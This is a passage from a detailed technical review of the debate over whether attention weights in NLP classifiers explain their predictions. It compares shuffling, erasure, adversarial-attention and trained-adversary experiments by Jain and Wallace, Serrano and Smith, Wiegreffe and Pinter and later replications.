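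A small change in the prediction means little if the attention weights were nearly equal, because shuffling them barely changes them. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change against the largest attention weight in each text. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight and shuffling still barely moved the prediction. These cases are hard to reconcile with the usual reading of a heatmap. If one word in a long text has 80% of the attention, nearly every shuffle gives that 80% to some other word. If the median change is near zero, the prediction stayed nearly the same in at least half of the shuffles, even though most of the attention had moved to an arbitrary word.

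### Searching for a different heatmap

Shuffling shows what happens with typical alternative weights. Jain and Wallace also searched for the most extreme ones, which they call adversarial attention: weights as far as possible from the original that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For each text they looked for *k* such distributions, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, by solving

maximize f = Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

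subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

Here α̂ is the original attention, ŷ the original prediction, and ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ the prediction with the weights α⁽ⁱ⁾. The first sum increases as the alternatives move away from the original attention. The second increases as they move away from each other, so that the search does not return the same heatmap *k* times. The threshold ε is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

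Standard optimizers handle a penalty more easily than a strict limit, so Jain and Wallace replaced the limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

maximize f − (λ/k) · Σᵢ max(0, TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) − ε), with λ = 500

Both versions of the paper print a plus sign before the penalty. That would reward the search for changing the prediction, so the intended sign must be minus. With five alternatives, exceeding the threshold by 0.01 lowers the score by 1, which is more than any single alternative could gain in JSD.

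The penalty discourages changes of more than ε in the prediction but doesn't rule them out, so after the search Jain and Wallace discarded any alternative that exceeded this limit. The largest JSD among the rest is the text's ε-max JSD. For "a dull film", the most distant weights that keep the probability within 0.01 of the original are about 0.41 on "a", 0.59 on "dull" and 0 on "film". Their JSD from the original weights is only 0.115, and "dull" still has most of the attention. An ε-max JSD near the maximum of 0.69 would mean that a heatmap with almost no overlap with the original gives nearly the same prediction.

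Jain and Wallace drew a histogram of the ε-max JSD for each data set, colored by predicted class. In many of the histograms, much of the mass lies toward 0.69. They had hoped that strongly peaked attention would be harder to replace, but found only a weak tendency for this. In every data set, the search still found a very different heatmap for some texts with one dominant weight.

The search can miss better solutions, so the ε-max JSD is a lower bound on the true maximum. A value near 0.69 proves that a very different heatmap exists, but a low value may only mean that the search missed it.

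Some of these alternatives are less surprising than others. One example asks "Where is Sandra?" after the text "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden". Either mention of the garden supplies the answer, so attention could move from one to the other without changing the answer. The film review, where attention moved from "waste" to "was", is harder to explain away. The search does not explain why so many weightings can lead to one output.

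### The diabetes exception

On hospital notes that the model classified as positive for diabetes, attention behaved much as it should if it explained the predictions. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a lot, and the adversarial search mostly found only weights close to the original. On notes classified as negative, the search found very different weights, as it did on most other tasks.

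Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops when they receive little attention. This would also account for the negative notes, because a note with none of these words would get the same prediction wherever the attention goes. That prediction would depend on the absence of these words, which a heatmap cannot highlight.

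Jain and Wallace regard the positive diabetes notes as an exception. A plausible cause is that a few words are enough to identify a positive note, and other tasks with this property might be exceptions too. They found that attention agreed better with the importance scores on the diabetes notes and on the tweets about drug side effects, where a few words also identify the positive class.

In the preprint's results for the diabetes notes, however, τ between attention and gradients is lower for the positive notes (0.38) than for the negative ones (0.47), even though attention does far better on the positive notes in the other two tests. The length of the notes probably explains this. They average 1,858 words, so any one word takes part in about 0.1% of the pairs that τ counts, and whether attention finds the one word that decides the case has almost no effect on τ.

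### What Jain and Wallace concede

This fits a possibility that "Attention is not Explanation" raises, that attention and the importance scores agree about the top few words and disagree about the rest. The paper does not test this, because doing so would require choosing how many words to include and then comparing two lists that may contain different words. It also leaves open whether gradients are a fair reference.

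Jain and Wallace also concede that their search chooses the adversarial weights freely, and that the model's own scoring function might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this a central point of their reply. A prediction may also have several valid explanations. Jain and Wallace would want a model to highlight all of them, but they accept that someone else might be satisfied with any one that is sufficient.

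*Attention is not Explanation* tests only a handful of simple attention designs, mostly on top of recurrent encoders, and does not study translation or other tasks in which the output is a sequence. Its abstract nonetheless concludes in general terms that standard attention does not meaningfully explain predictions and should not be used as an explanation.

### A lower bar

In all of these tests, attention can fail because of the encoder rather than the attention layer. If the encoder has spread the meaning of "waste" over the whole review, the weight on "waste" cannot represent the word's importance, however well the attention layer works. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) avoided this problem by ignoring everything before the attention layer and testing only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by their effect on the output. They called this the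 lowest standard one might expect attention to meet.

Serrano and Smith worked independently of Jain and Wallace, at about the same time, and used harder classification tasks. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews on scales of five or ten. Half of the models were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and another that combines the sentence vectors. The other half had a single attention layer over all the words. On each dataset, Serrano and Smith trained both kinds with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that covers only two neighbors on either side of a word, and with no encoder, for a total of 24 models. They tested the last attention layer of each model, so in the hierarchical models the items they erased were whole sentences.

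The idea of erasure came from earlier work. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased input words, hidden units and parts of word vectors to see how a network's output changed. They also trained a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision. Serrano and Smith set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training, which alone might change the output.

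Erasing "dull" from "a dull film" leaves weights of 0.38 on "a" and 0.62 on "film" and raises the probability of a positive review to 0.35, just as leaving the word out did. Serrano and Smith measured such changes by the JSD between the output distributions before and after the erasure, here 0.11, and by whether the decision flips, meaning that a different class becomes the most probable. An erasure can change the output a great deal without flipping the decision. Here the decision stays negative because 0.35 is still below one half.

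### Erasing one weight

For each text, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the highest attention weight and, separately, an item chosen at random from the others. They subtracted the JSD for the random item from the JSD for the top item. The difference is positive if the top item matters more, and it was positive in the vast majority of cases, which supports using attention weights to judge importance. Where the difference was negative, it was usually close to zero, and the two items tended to have nearly equal weights.

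The positive differences in effect were often near zero, even when the top item had 0.4 more attention than the random one. They rose clearly only when a single item had most of the attention.

The decision-flip results are similarly mixed. The table gives the percentage of test texts in each category for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

| Data set | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
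|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When exactly one of the two erasures flips the decision, it is the erasure of the top item in 74% of cases on Amazon and 90% on IMDb, with the other data sets in between. Attention therefore helps identify which sentence matters more. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changes the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these models attend to sentences and the texts are short, averaging from 4 sentences on Amazon to 16 on IMDb.

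Repetition probably explains part of this. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. The top sentence can then be a good reason for the decision even if the model could have made the same decision without it, so the last column of the table is weaker evidence against attention than it may seem.

### Erasing until the decision flips

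To deal with repetition, Serrano and Smith erased items one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. A good ranking puts the items that produced the decision at the top, so erasing a few of them should flip it. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose erasure flips the decision, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they compared attention with other rankings instead. If another ranking repeatedly flips decisions with fewer erasures, the attention ranking cannot be a good guide to what those decisions depended on.

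Besides a random order, they used two rankings based on gradients. The first orders the items by how fast the probability of the predicted class rises as an item's attention weight increases. The second multiplies this gradient by the attention weight. Jain and Wallace's gradient instead concerns changes to the input words.

Removing items in order of attention weight usually changed the model's decision with fewer removals than a random order, but often took many more than both gradient rankings. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

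The gradient has an advantage over attention weights because its sign shows whether an item counts for or against the predicted class. Attention weights are never negative, so a sentence that counts against the prediction may have a high weight, and erasing it makes the model more confident. A heatmap of attention weights has the same limitation, since it shows supporting and opposing evidence in the same color.

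The gap between the attention and gradient rankings is smaller when only the top item is erased. Serrano and Smith found that in 14 of the 24 models, erasing the top item by attention flipped the decision more often than erasing the top item by gradient. The gradient ranking leads overall because of texts in which several items must be erased to flip the decision. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient did better than ranking by attention alone in all 24 models, sometimes by a wide margin. In the model with a single attention layer and a convolutional encoder, erasing the top word by this product flipped 35% of the decisions on Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for the word with the most attention.

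None of the rankings gave short explanations in the recurrent models. Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large fraction of a text's words before the model's decision changed. This is more than one would expect, because a single attention layer over hundreds of words gives large weights to only a few of them. For some combinations of model and ranking, the decision stayed the same for at least half of the texts until practically every item was gone. An explanation of several hundred words is of little use to a reader, even if it is faithful.

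### The effect of the encoder

Decisions flipped much sooner in models with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and sooner still in models with no encoder. The difference was large for models that attend to words and much smaller for hierarchical models. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states, so the model can lose most of those states and still reach the same decision. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the BiLSTM and may explain why shuffling its attention had so little effect.

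Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better, although ranking by the product of the two was still often the most efficient. Dropping the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy moderately. Among models with a single attention layer, the loss ranged from 3 percentage points on Yahoo Answers to 6 on Amazon. Someone who needs informative attention weights might accept that loss.

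The encoder only partly explains attention's failures. Serrano and Smith erased hidden states, not words, so a weight could pass their tests without indicating anything about the original word. In most of the models with encoders, attention still failed to find the smallest set of hidden states whose erasure would change the decision.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" covers only text classification and the last attention layer of fairly small models. It does not test multi-headed attention or self-attention, and it notes that decision flips would be too crude a measure for translation or language modeling, where almost any change can alter the output. It also counts an item as important only if it supports the winning class, though a high weight might mark an item that moves the output toward another class.

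Serrano and Smith draw a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace. They argue that attention "noisily predicts" how important the parts of an input are to a model, but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". If one sentence receives far more attention than another, it probably had a greater effect on the decision, but the sentences with the most attention are not necessarily the ones the decision depended on.

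## The case that attention has not been ruled out

Wiegreffe and Pinter find Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing, so both sides accept that attention agrees poorly with gradients in BiLSTM models. But Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute the inference that if very different weights can give the same prediction, the original weights do not explain it.

An exchange of blog posts had already narrowed the argument. In the first post, an early version of their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to rank correlation as a measure and to missing baselines. Jain replied with another post, and he and Wallace uploaded a revised paper that addressed some of the objections. Wiegreffe and Pinter respond to that revised version.

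### Weights belong to the model that computed them

Training adjusts the scoring function together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that function and set them at will. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention looked like an explanation because training led the model to put these weights on these words, and that detaching the weights removes this reason. No trained model produced the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace also searched for them separately for each text, so no single scoring function may be able to produce them all.

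Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe recounted Jain's answer in their 2023 joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* He agrees that the attention mechanism as a whole is the right thing to study, but asks why, in that case, papers print heatmaps for a handful of examples. A heatmap shows the weights without the function that computed them, so anyone who insists on studying the two together also has a reason to distrust heatmaps.

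Despite this objection, Jain and Wallace's search does show how the trained output layer responds to other attention weights, because it leaves the hidden states and the output layer unchanged. But it can't show that training could have produced a model that assigns those weights by itself, which can only be tested by training such a model.

### An explanation, not the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter's second argument is that people offer attention as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another one doesn't refute the first. They add that alternatives are bound to exist, because a two-class model reduces a whole text to one number. Keeping that number fixed imposes one equation on the weights, and making them sum to 1 imposes another. In the invented review "a dull film", there are three weights and two equations, so the weights can still move in one direction. Every weighting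 on the line from (0, 0.60, 0.40) to (0.33, 0.67, 0) gives exactly the original prediction. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 directions. When a model chooses among many answers, keeping its prediction fixed imposes more equations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights disturbed predictions much more on the questions about CNN articles.

Jain accepts that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention identifies the one the model used. This is harder to answer. The model did use the original weights to compute its average, and the existence of alternative weights doesn't change that. But a word's contribution also depends on the vector that its weight multiplies.

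Wiegreffe and Pinter don't rely on this argument. They grant that for a faithful explanation, it matters whether a model can reach the same prediction with very different attention, because attention would then not show how the inputs led to the output. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten go further than either side, arguing from the philosophy of science that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations.

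In a talk on their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter set out three conditions that faithful attention should meet: it is necessary for the model to perform well, it is hard to manipulate, and it works outside the model that produced it. They devised four tests of these conditions and ran them on six of Jain and Wallace's binary classification tasks, using the same BiLSTM design with additive attention. One of the six tasks, Anemia, is to classify hospital notes as concerning either acute or chronic anemia.

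### Does the task need attention?

In the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model with the same weight on every hidden state, instead of learned attention weights, and compared F1 scores. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so if the score barely falls, the task cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything.

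Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained very similar models with ordinary attention and switched to uniform weights only after training. The last column of the table gives the resulting loss.

| Data set | F1 with attention | F1 when trained with uniform weights | Loss | Loss when uniform weights replace trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
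| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that AG News (telling world news from business news) and 20 Newsgroups are unsuitable for the debate, and drop both. They keep SST as a borderline case, but its loss is almost the same as that of 20 Newsgroups, so keeping one and dropping the other is fairly arbitrary.

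The last column supports their first argument. A model trained with uniform weights does nearly as well as one trained with attention, but a model trained with attention does much worse when attention is removed. The encoder and output layer have evidently adapted to the weights they were trained with, so those weights cannot be freely replaced.

The same column weakens the case for dropping 20 Newsgroups. The task doesn't need attention, but a model trained with attention loses almost 0.1 in F1 without it. That model depends on its attention weights, so it still makes sense to ask whether its heatmaps explain its predictions.

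### How much attention varies anyway

The second test is the comparison of eight random seeds described earlier, which Wiegreffe and Pinter used as a baseline for Jain and Wallace's adversarial heatmaps. Compared with the variation between seeds, the adversarial differences look unremarkable on notes without diabetes but are unusual on SST.

Stable weights needn't be important ones. Training leads to similar attention on SST every time, and yet a plain average is almost as accurate.

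Variation between seeds can also be evidence against attention as an explanation. If models that predict equally well attend to different words, attention fails the condition that it be hard to manipulate, because it changes even when no one is trying to change it. A defender can reply that the eight models may reach their predictions in different ways, so each heatmap could be faithful to its own model. The seed test can't tell which is true because it only compares models with one another, not each heatmap with what happened inside its own model.

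### Lending the weights to a simpler network

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that processes each word separately (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. They gave it fixed attention weights for each text during training and testing, and measured how well it learned the task. Weights that mark informative words should help such a network. If adversarial weights are a genuine alternative to the base model's weights, they should help it as much as the base model's weights do.

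"Attention is not not Explanation" compares uniform weights, weights that the small network learns itself, weights from the base BiLSTM, and weights from an adversary, a second BiLSTM trained to copy the base model's predictions while using different attention weights. The table gives the F1 score for each.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
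| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network scores higher on every data set with the base model's weights than with the weights it learns itself. With the base model's weights, it even outscores the BiLSTM trained with uniform attention. These results are the best evidence in the paper that trained attention isn't arbitrary. On SST and IMDb, the small network does much worse with the adversary's weights than with no weighting.

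Anemia is an exception, since the adversary's weights work as well there as the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive notes and to a handful of telltale words that an adversary can't easily avoid. They suggest that this adversary therefore stayed closer to the base model, with an average JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. That difference seems too small to explain the result. A JSD of 0.58 still means that at least 83% of the attention moved on average, by the upper bound on JSD given earlier. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's own criterion, the adversary's weights are a real alternative on this data set.

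The larger problem is that the test measures whether the weights mark useful words, while a faithful explanation has to identify what the base model relied on. Weights from a dictionary of sentiment words would probably also help the small network classify reviews, even though they would have no connection to the BiLSTM. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, therefore treat the result as evidence against the claim that attention is not explanation, but not as proof that it is.

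The weights may also help because the BiLSTM has processed the whole review before it computes them. In a mixed review, it could give the negative words more weight when the review as a whole is negative. The small network would then receive part of the answer through the weights. This might be how a network that processes words one by one reaches 0.905 on IMDb, about the same as the BiLSTM's 0.902.

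The adversary's poor scores are similarly ambiguous. Amini and Kosseim give the example of deciding whether "football is life" is about sports or fruit. Only "football" is informative, but a recurrent encoder can carry that information to the hidden state at "is". Attention on "is" would then suit that encoder but be useless to a network that has only the word itself. The adversary's weights could therefore score poorly in such a network even if they were right for the adversary's own hidden states.

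In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for a general audience, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) acknowledge that this kind of mixing makes heatmaps misleading.

### Training an adversary

The fourth test answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own complaint that no trained model produces Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. They trained a complete second model, with its own encoder, scoring function and output layer, to make the same predictions as the base model with different attention. For each text, training minimizes

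L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and αₐ are the adversary's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ_b and α_b are the base model's. The correct labels do not appear in the formula. As Wiegreffe and Pinter's published code shows, training the adversary requires the base model's saved predictions and attention weights and a value for λ.

The number λ sets how much training rewards attention that differs from the original model's, relative to matching that model's predictions. At λ = 0, the adversary is trained only to match the predictions. As λ increases, training allows larger errors in the predictions in exchange for a greater difference in attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts, including test texts it was not trained on.

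The formula uses KL, but Wiegreffe and Pinter report the results in JSD. If the adversary puts all its attention on a word that had a weight of 0.001 in the base model, KL is 6.9 and JSD is 0.689. If the word's weight was one in a million, KL doubles to 13.8, while JSD rises only to its ceiling of 0.693. Training on KL therefore continues to reward changes that barely affect JSD. An adversary trained directly on JSD might reach the same JSD with a lower TVD.

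### Reading the curve

Each value of λ produces one adversary, with an average JSD from the base model's attention and an average TVD from the base model's predictions. Plotting JSD horizontally and TVD vertically gives a curve that shows how much the predictions change as attention moves away from the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried between 10 and 16 values of λ on each of four data sets. These are some of their results for IMDb.

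| λ | F1 | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0004 | 0.906 | 0.015 | 0.202 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

A convex curve stays low for most of its length and turns upward near the end. This favors the critics, because attention can change a lot before the predictions change much. A concave curve rises steeply from the start, so even a modest change in attention noticeably changes the predictions, which favors the defenders. Wiegreffe and Pinter say on their conference poster that a fast rise in the prediction difference supports attention as a faithful explanation and a slow rise does not.

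The IMDb curve is convex. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.0008, JSD rises by 0.362 and TVD by only 0.003. From there to λ = 0.005, JSD rises by another 0.286 and TVD by 0.024, so TVD increases about ten times as much per unit of JSD. The adversary at λ = 0.0008 has the same F1 as the plain copy and nearly the same predictions as the base model, but at least 58% of its attention is on different words than the base model's.

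Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their curves are convex and that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. Using JSD for the horizontal axis doesn't create this shape, because a rising convex curve would be even more convex if plotted against the square root of JSD, which is a true distance.

On SST, raising λ by 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, increased JSD from 0.150 to 0.514 and left TVD at 0.036. The plain copy had a TVD of 0.032, so moving attention that far added almost no error beyond that of ordinary imitation. Training seems to settle either near the base model's attention or far from it, with no stable middle. The exact position of the jump is not very informative, because Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the best training epoch for SST by its score on the test set, and the next few values of λ gave JSDs ranging from 0.420 to 0.518.

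The defenders' strongest evidence comes from the diabetes notes, where F1 drops from 0.779 for the plain copy to 0.643 for the most distant adversary. The curve for the positive notes alone is nearly concave. Jain and Wallace had used a quite different method and found the same exception, with attention hard to replace on the positive notes. Averaging over all notes partly hides this exception because only a fifth of the test notes are positive.

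The curves also show that, for a similar JSD, Jain and Wallace's per-text search changes the predictions far less than the trained adversaries do. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the search makes attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several. Both kept the predicted probability of a positive review above 0.998.

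Part of this gap arises because a trained adversary must first learn to imitate the base model, which has nothing to do with attention. Jain and Wallace's search starts from the base model's own hidden states, so its error is zero at the original weights. On IMDb, imitation error alone accounts for 0.011 of the 0.014 in TVD at λ = 0.0008.

Four years later, Jain and Wiegreffe presented a second reading, in which even the steeper curves don't support attention as a faithful explanation, because the differences in prediction are small in absolute terms and attention varies a lot between seeds. The largest average TVD on any data set is 0.086, for an Anemia adversary whose attention has practically no overlap with the base model's. Whether that difference is large or small depends on how much change in the predictions one is willing to ignore, which can't be determined from the shape of the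 curve.

### Objections to the adversary

Tutek and Šnajder were at first somewhat enthusiastic about using the trained adversary, but they drew few conclusions from it. They object that the adversary has to copy every prediction of the base model, including the mistakes. A model that makes the same mistakes probably relies on the same patterns in the data, so it tends to attend to the same words. In their view, this severely narrows the search for different attention weights.

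If they are right, the curves overstate how much predictions change when attention moves, and the critics' case is stronger than it looks. But the requirement to match the original model's predictions is hard to give up, because Jain and Wallace claim that different attention can give the same prediction. An adversary trained on the correct labels would only be another accurate classifier that attends to other words, which would be less surprising.

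Tutek and Šnajder also object that, without knowing which words are relevant, one can't tell whether a high JSD comes from an equally reasonable explanation or a misleading one. They recommend data sets in which people have marked the words that matter for the decision.

A more basic problem is that the adversary is a different model. It has different hidden states, so its heatmap and the base model's can each be correct for the model that produced it. Finding a successful adversary shows that the task and the predictions don't determine the attention, but not that the original heatmap misdescribes the original model. Jain and Wallace's search avoids this problem by using the base model's own hidden states, but the attention weights it tests, unlike the adversary's, were not computed by any model.

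### Replications

Amini and Kosseim simplified the trained adversary. They replaced KL with JSD and rescaled JSD and TVD to run from 0 to 1. Because both terms are bounded, they could drop λ and train only one adversary per base model. Their faithfulness score is the rescaled TVD divided by the rescaled JSD, with a maximum of 1. A low score means that the adversary copied the base model's predictions with very different attention.

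They averaged results over nine random seeds for each combination of data set and encoder. The encoder was either a BiLSTM or an MLP that processes each word separately. They also made artificial data sets. In the most extreme one, each text has 50 to 100 tokens, of which one is a positive or negative word and the rest are all "something". TVD in this table runs only from 0 to 0.5.

| Data set | BiLSTM: TVD | BiLSTM: JSD | BiLSTM: score | MLP: TVD | MLP: JSD | MLP: score |
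|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.038 | 0.691 | 0.08 | 0.190 | 0.689 | 0.38 |
| SST | 0.034 | 0.626 | 0.08 | 0.173 | 0.656 | 0.36 |
| Diabetes | 0.018 | 0.693 | 0.04 | 0.147 | 0.691 | 0.29 |
| Anemia | 0.058 | 0.693 | 0.12 | 0.093 | 0.692 | 0.19 |
| One informative word | 0.015 | 0.693 | 0.03 | 0.231 | 0.393 | 0.82 |

For the BiLSTM, the results on IMDb and SST nearly match the far end of Wiegreffe and Pinter's curves. On the diabetes notes, Amini and Kosseim's adversary imitated the predictions much more closely than Wiegreffe and Pinter's did (a TVD of 0.018 versus 0.069). Amini and Kosseim attribute this mainly to their base model, which reached an F1 of only 0.733 there, so this result is weak evidence against the diabetes exception.

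With the MLP, the adversary could not match the base model's predictions while using different attention weights, and it mostly failed to match the predictions. On the data with one informative word, its TVD was 0.231, close to the 0.25 it would get by predicting a probability of one half for every text, if the base model is always confident. Attention is much harder to replace when each hidden state contains only its own word. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, found about encoders using other methods.

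The artificial data also shows what a successful adversary can prove. The label depends on one word, so a correct explanation has to identify that word. The BiLSTM adversary's attention has almost no overlap with the base model's, so at most one of the two heatmaps can highlight that word. The other must highlight copies of "something", although both models are accurate. A reader therefore can't trust a BiLSTM's heatmap just because the model performs well. But the base model's heatmap may be correct, and if it is, the adversary's success is not evidence against it.

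Wen and colleagues repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training on seven classification data sets, using the same values of λ where those existed. They also obtained models with similar predictions and different attention, though the distances varied. On SST, at the value of λ just past the jump, JSD was 0.316, compared with Wiegreffe and Pinter's 0.514. On AG News, JSD reached 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009, as expected for a task that hardly needs attention.

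They then examined whether the adversary's attention still matches how informative its own hidden states are about its output. They grouped hidden states by attention rank, putting the most attended state of every text in the first group, the second most attended in the next, and so on. For each group they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In ordinary BiLSTM models with additive attention, groups with more attention also had more information about the output, with an average weighted Kendall's τ of 0.92. In the adversaries, τ was lower by at most 0.09.

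So when the adversary's attention moves to other positions, much of the information appears to move with it, as in the "football is life" example. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that a model's weights and hidden states belong together. But the result is about hidden states, and Wen and colleagues say a full explanation would still have to connect those states to the input words. Their method also pools many texts, so it can't confirm that the most attended state in a given review was the most informative one.

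Their attempt to extend the adversary beyond classification failed. When they trained it on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, its attention did not differ from the base model's. Attention may be harder to replace when a second text determines which words are relevant, which would fit the earlier observation that shuffling the weights changes answers about CNN articles. But Wen and colleagues give no figures for these attempts, and the failure may only mean that the method, or the choice of λ, did not suit the task.

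## The view that the answer depends on the task and on who needs the explanation

In most of the experiments so far, a model classifies a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argues that attention explains little in this case, but reflects the model's reasoning when a second text determines what to look for, as in question answering or translation.

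### Attention as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues start their argument from the formula for the attention weights. In a review classifier, the score of each hidden state depends only on that state and on vectors that are fixed after training. They show that such a layer has the form of a gating unit, a standard component that multiplies each part of its input by a number that controls how much gets through. In question answering and translation, the scores also depend on the question or on the translation so far, so the same sentence can get different weights.

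From this they infer that the weights in single-text models don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction, but the formula alone doesn't support that. If a gate blocked every word except "waste", a reader could learn a lot about the prediction from its settings. The support for their claim therefore has to come from their experiments, which repeat the uniform-weights test on more kinds of task. The table gives some results for recurrent models with additive attention. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for the two translation sets, which use BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

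| Task | Score with attention | Change when trained with uniform weights | Change when uniform weights replace trained ones | Change when trained weights are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
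| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translating image captions | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translating news commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Vashishth and colleagues report that training with uniform attention weights caused an average relative drop in performance of 0.1% for single texts, 49.5% for pairs of texts and 51.2% for translation. Their detailed results for single texts give a drop of about 0.6% instead, which is still far smaller than the other two.

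The results on sentence pairs are weaker evidence than they seem because of how the models work. To judge whether sentence B follows from sentence A, the model averages the hidden states of A and passes only that average to the output layer. B can affect the average only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the output layer gets no information about B, and accuracy on SNLI drops to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. This shows that the model needs both sentences, but not that the word with the largest weight led to the answer.

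Translation is a somewhat better test. A model trained with uniform weights sees the same average of the source sentence at every step, yet on image captions it still scores two thirds as high as a model that learns its weights. Replacing the learned weights with uniform ones after training lowers the score from 31.3 to 1.9, so the trained model depends heavily on them. That doesn't make them the best guide to which words mattered. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite work by Ding, Xu and Koehn in which other importance methods matched source words to their translations better than attention did.

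Vashishth and colleagues also found a limit to the division by task. The gating argument doesn't apply to BERT's self-attention, where every word has its own query, and shuffling BERT's weights lowered its accuracy on single-text tasks too.

They also asked annotators whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, the annotators saw a mix of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. The annotators found the original weights meaningful in 84% of IMDb reviews and 98.5% of questions about short artificial stories (the bAbI data). Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy from 91% to 84% on the reviews, but from 98% to 24% on the bAbI questions. The heatmaps were convincing on both tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from them that only the bAbI model depended much on its weights.

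### How faithful is faithful enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the dispute to unstated assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace's search for other heatmaps depends on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. If so, two very different heatmaps for the same review and prediction can't both be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary relies more on the assumption that two different models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend either assumption, and the second seems doubtful, since two students can give the same answers on a test by reasoning differently.

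Heatmaps also involve the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This is false for "not good", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

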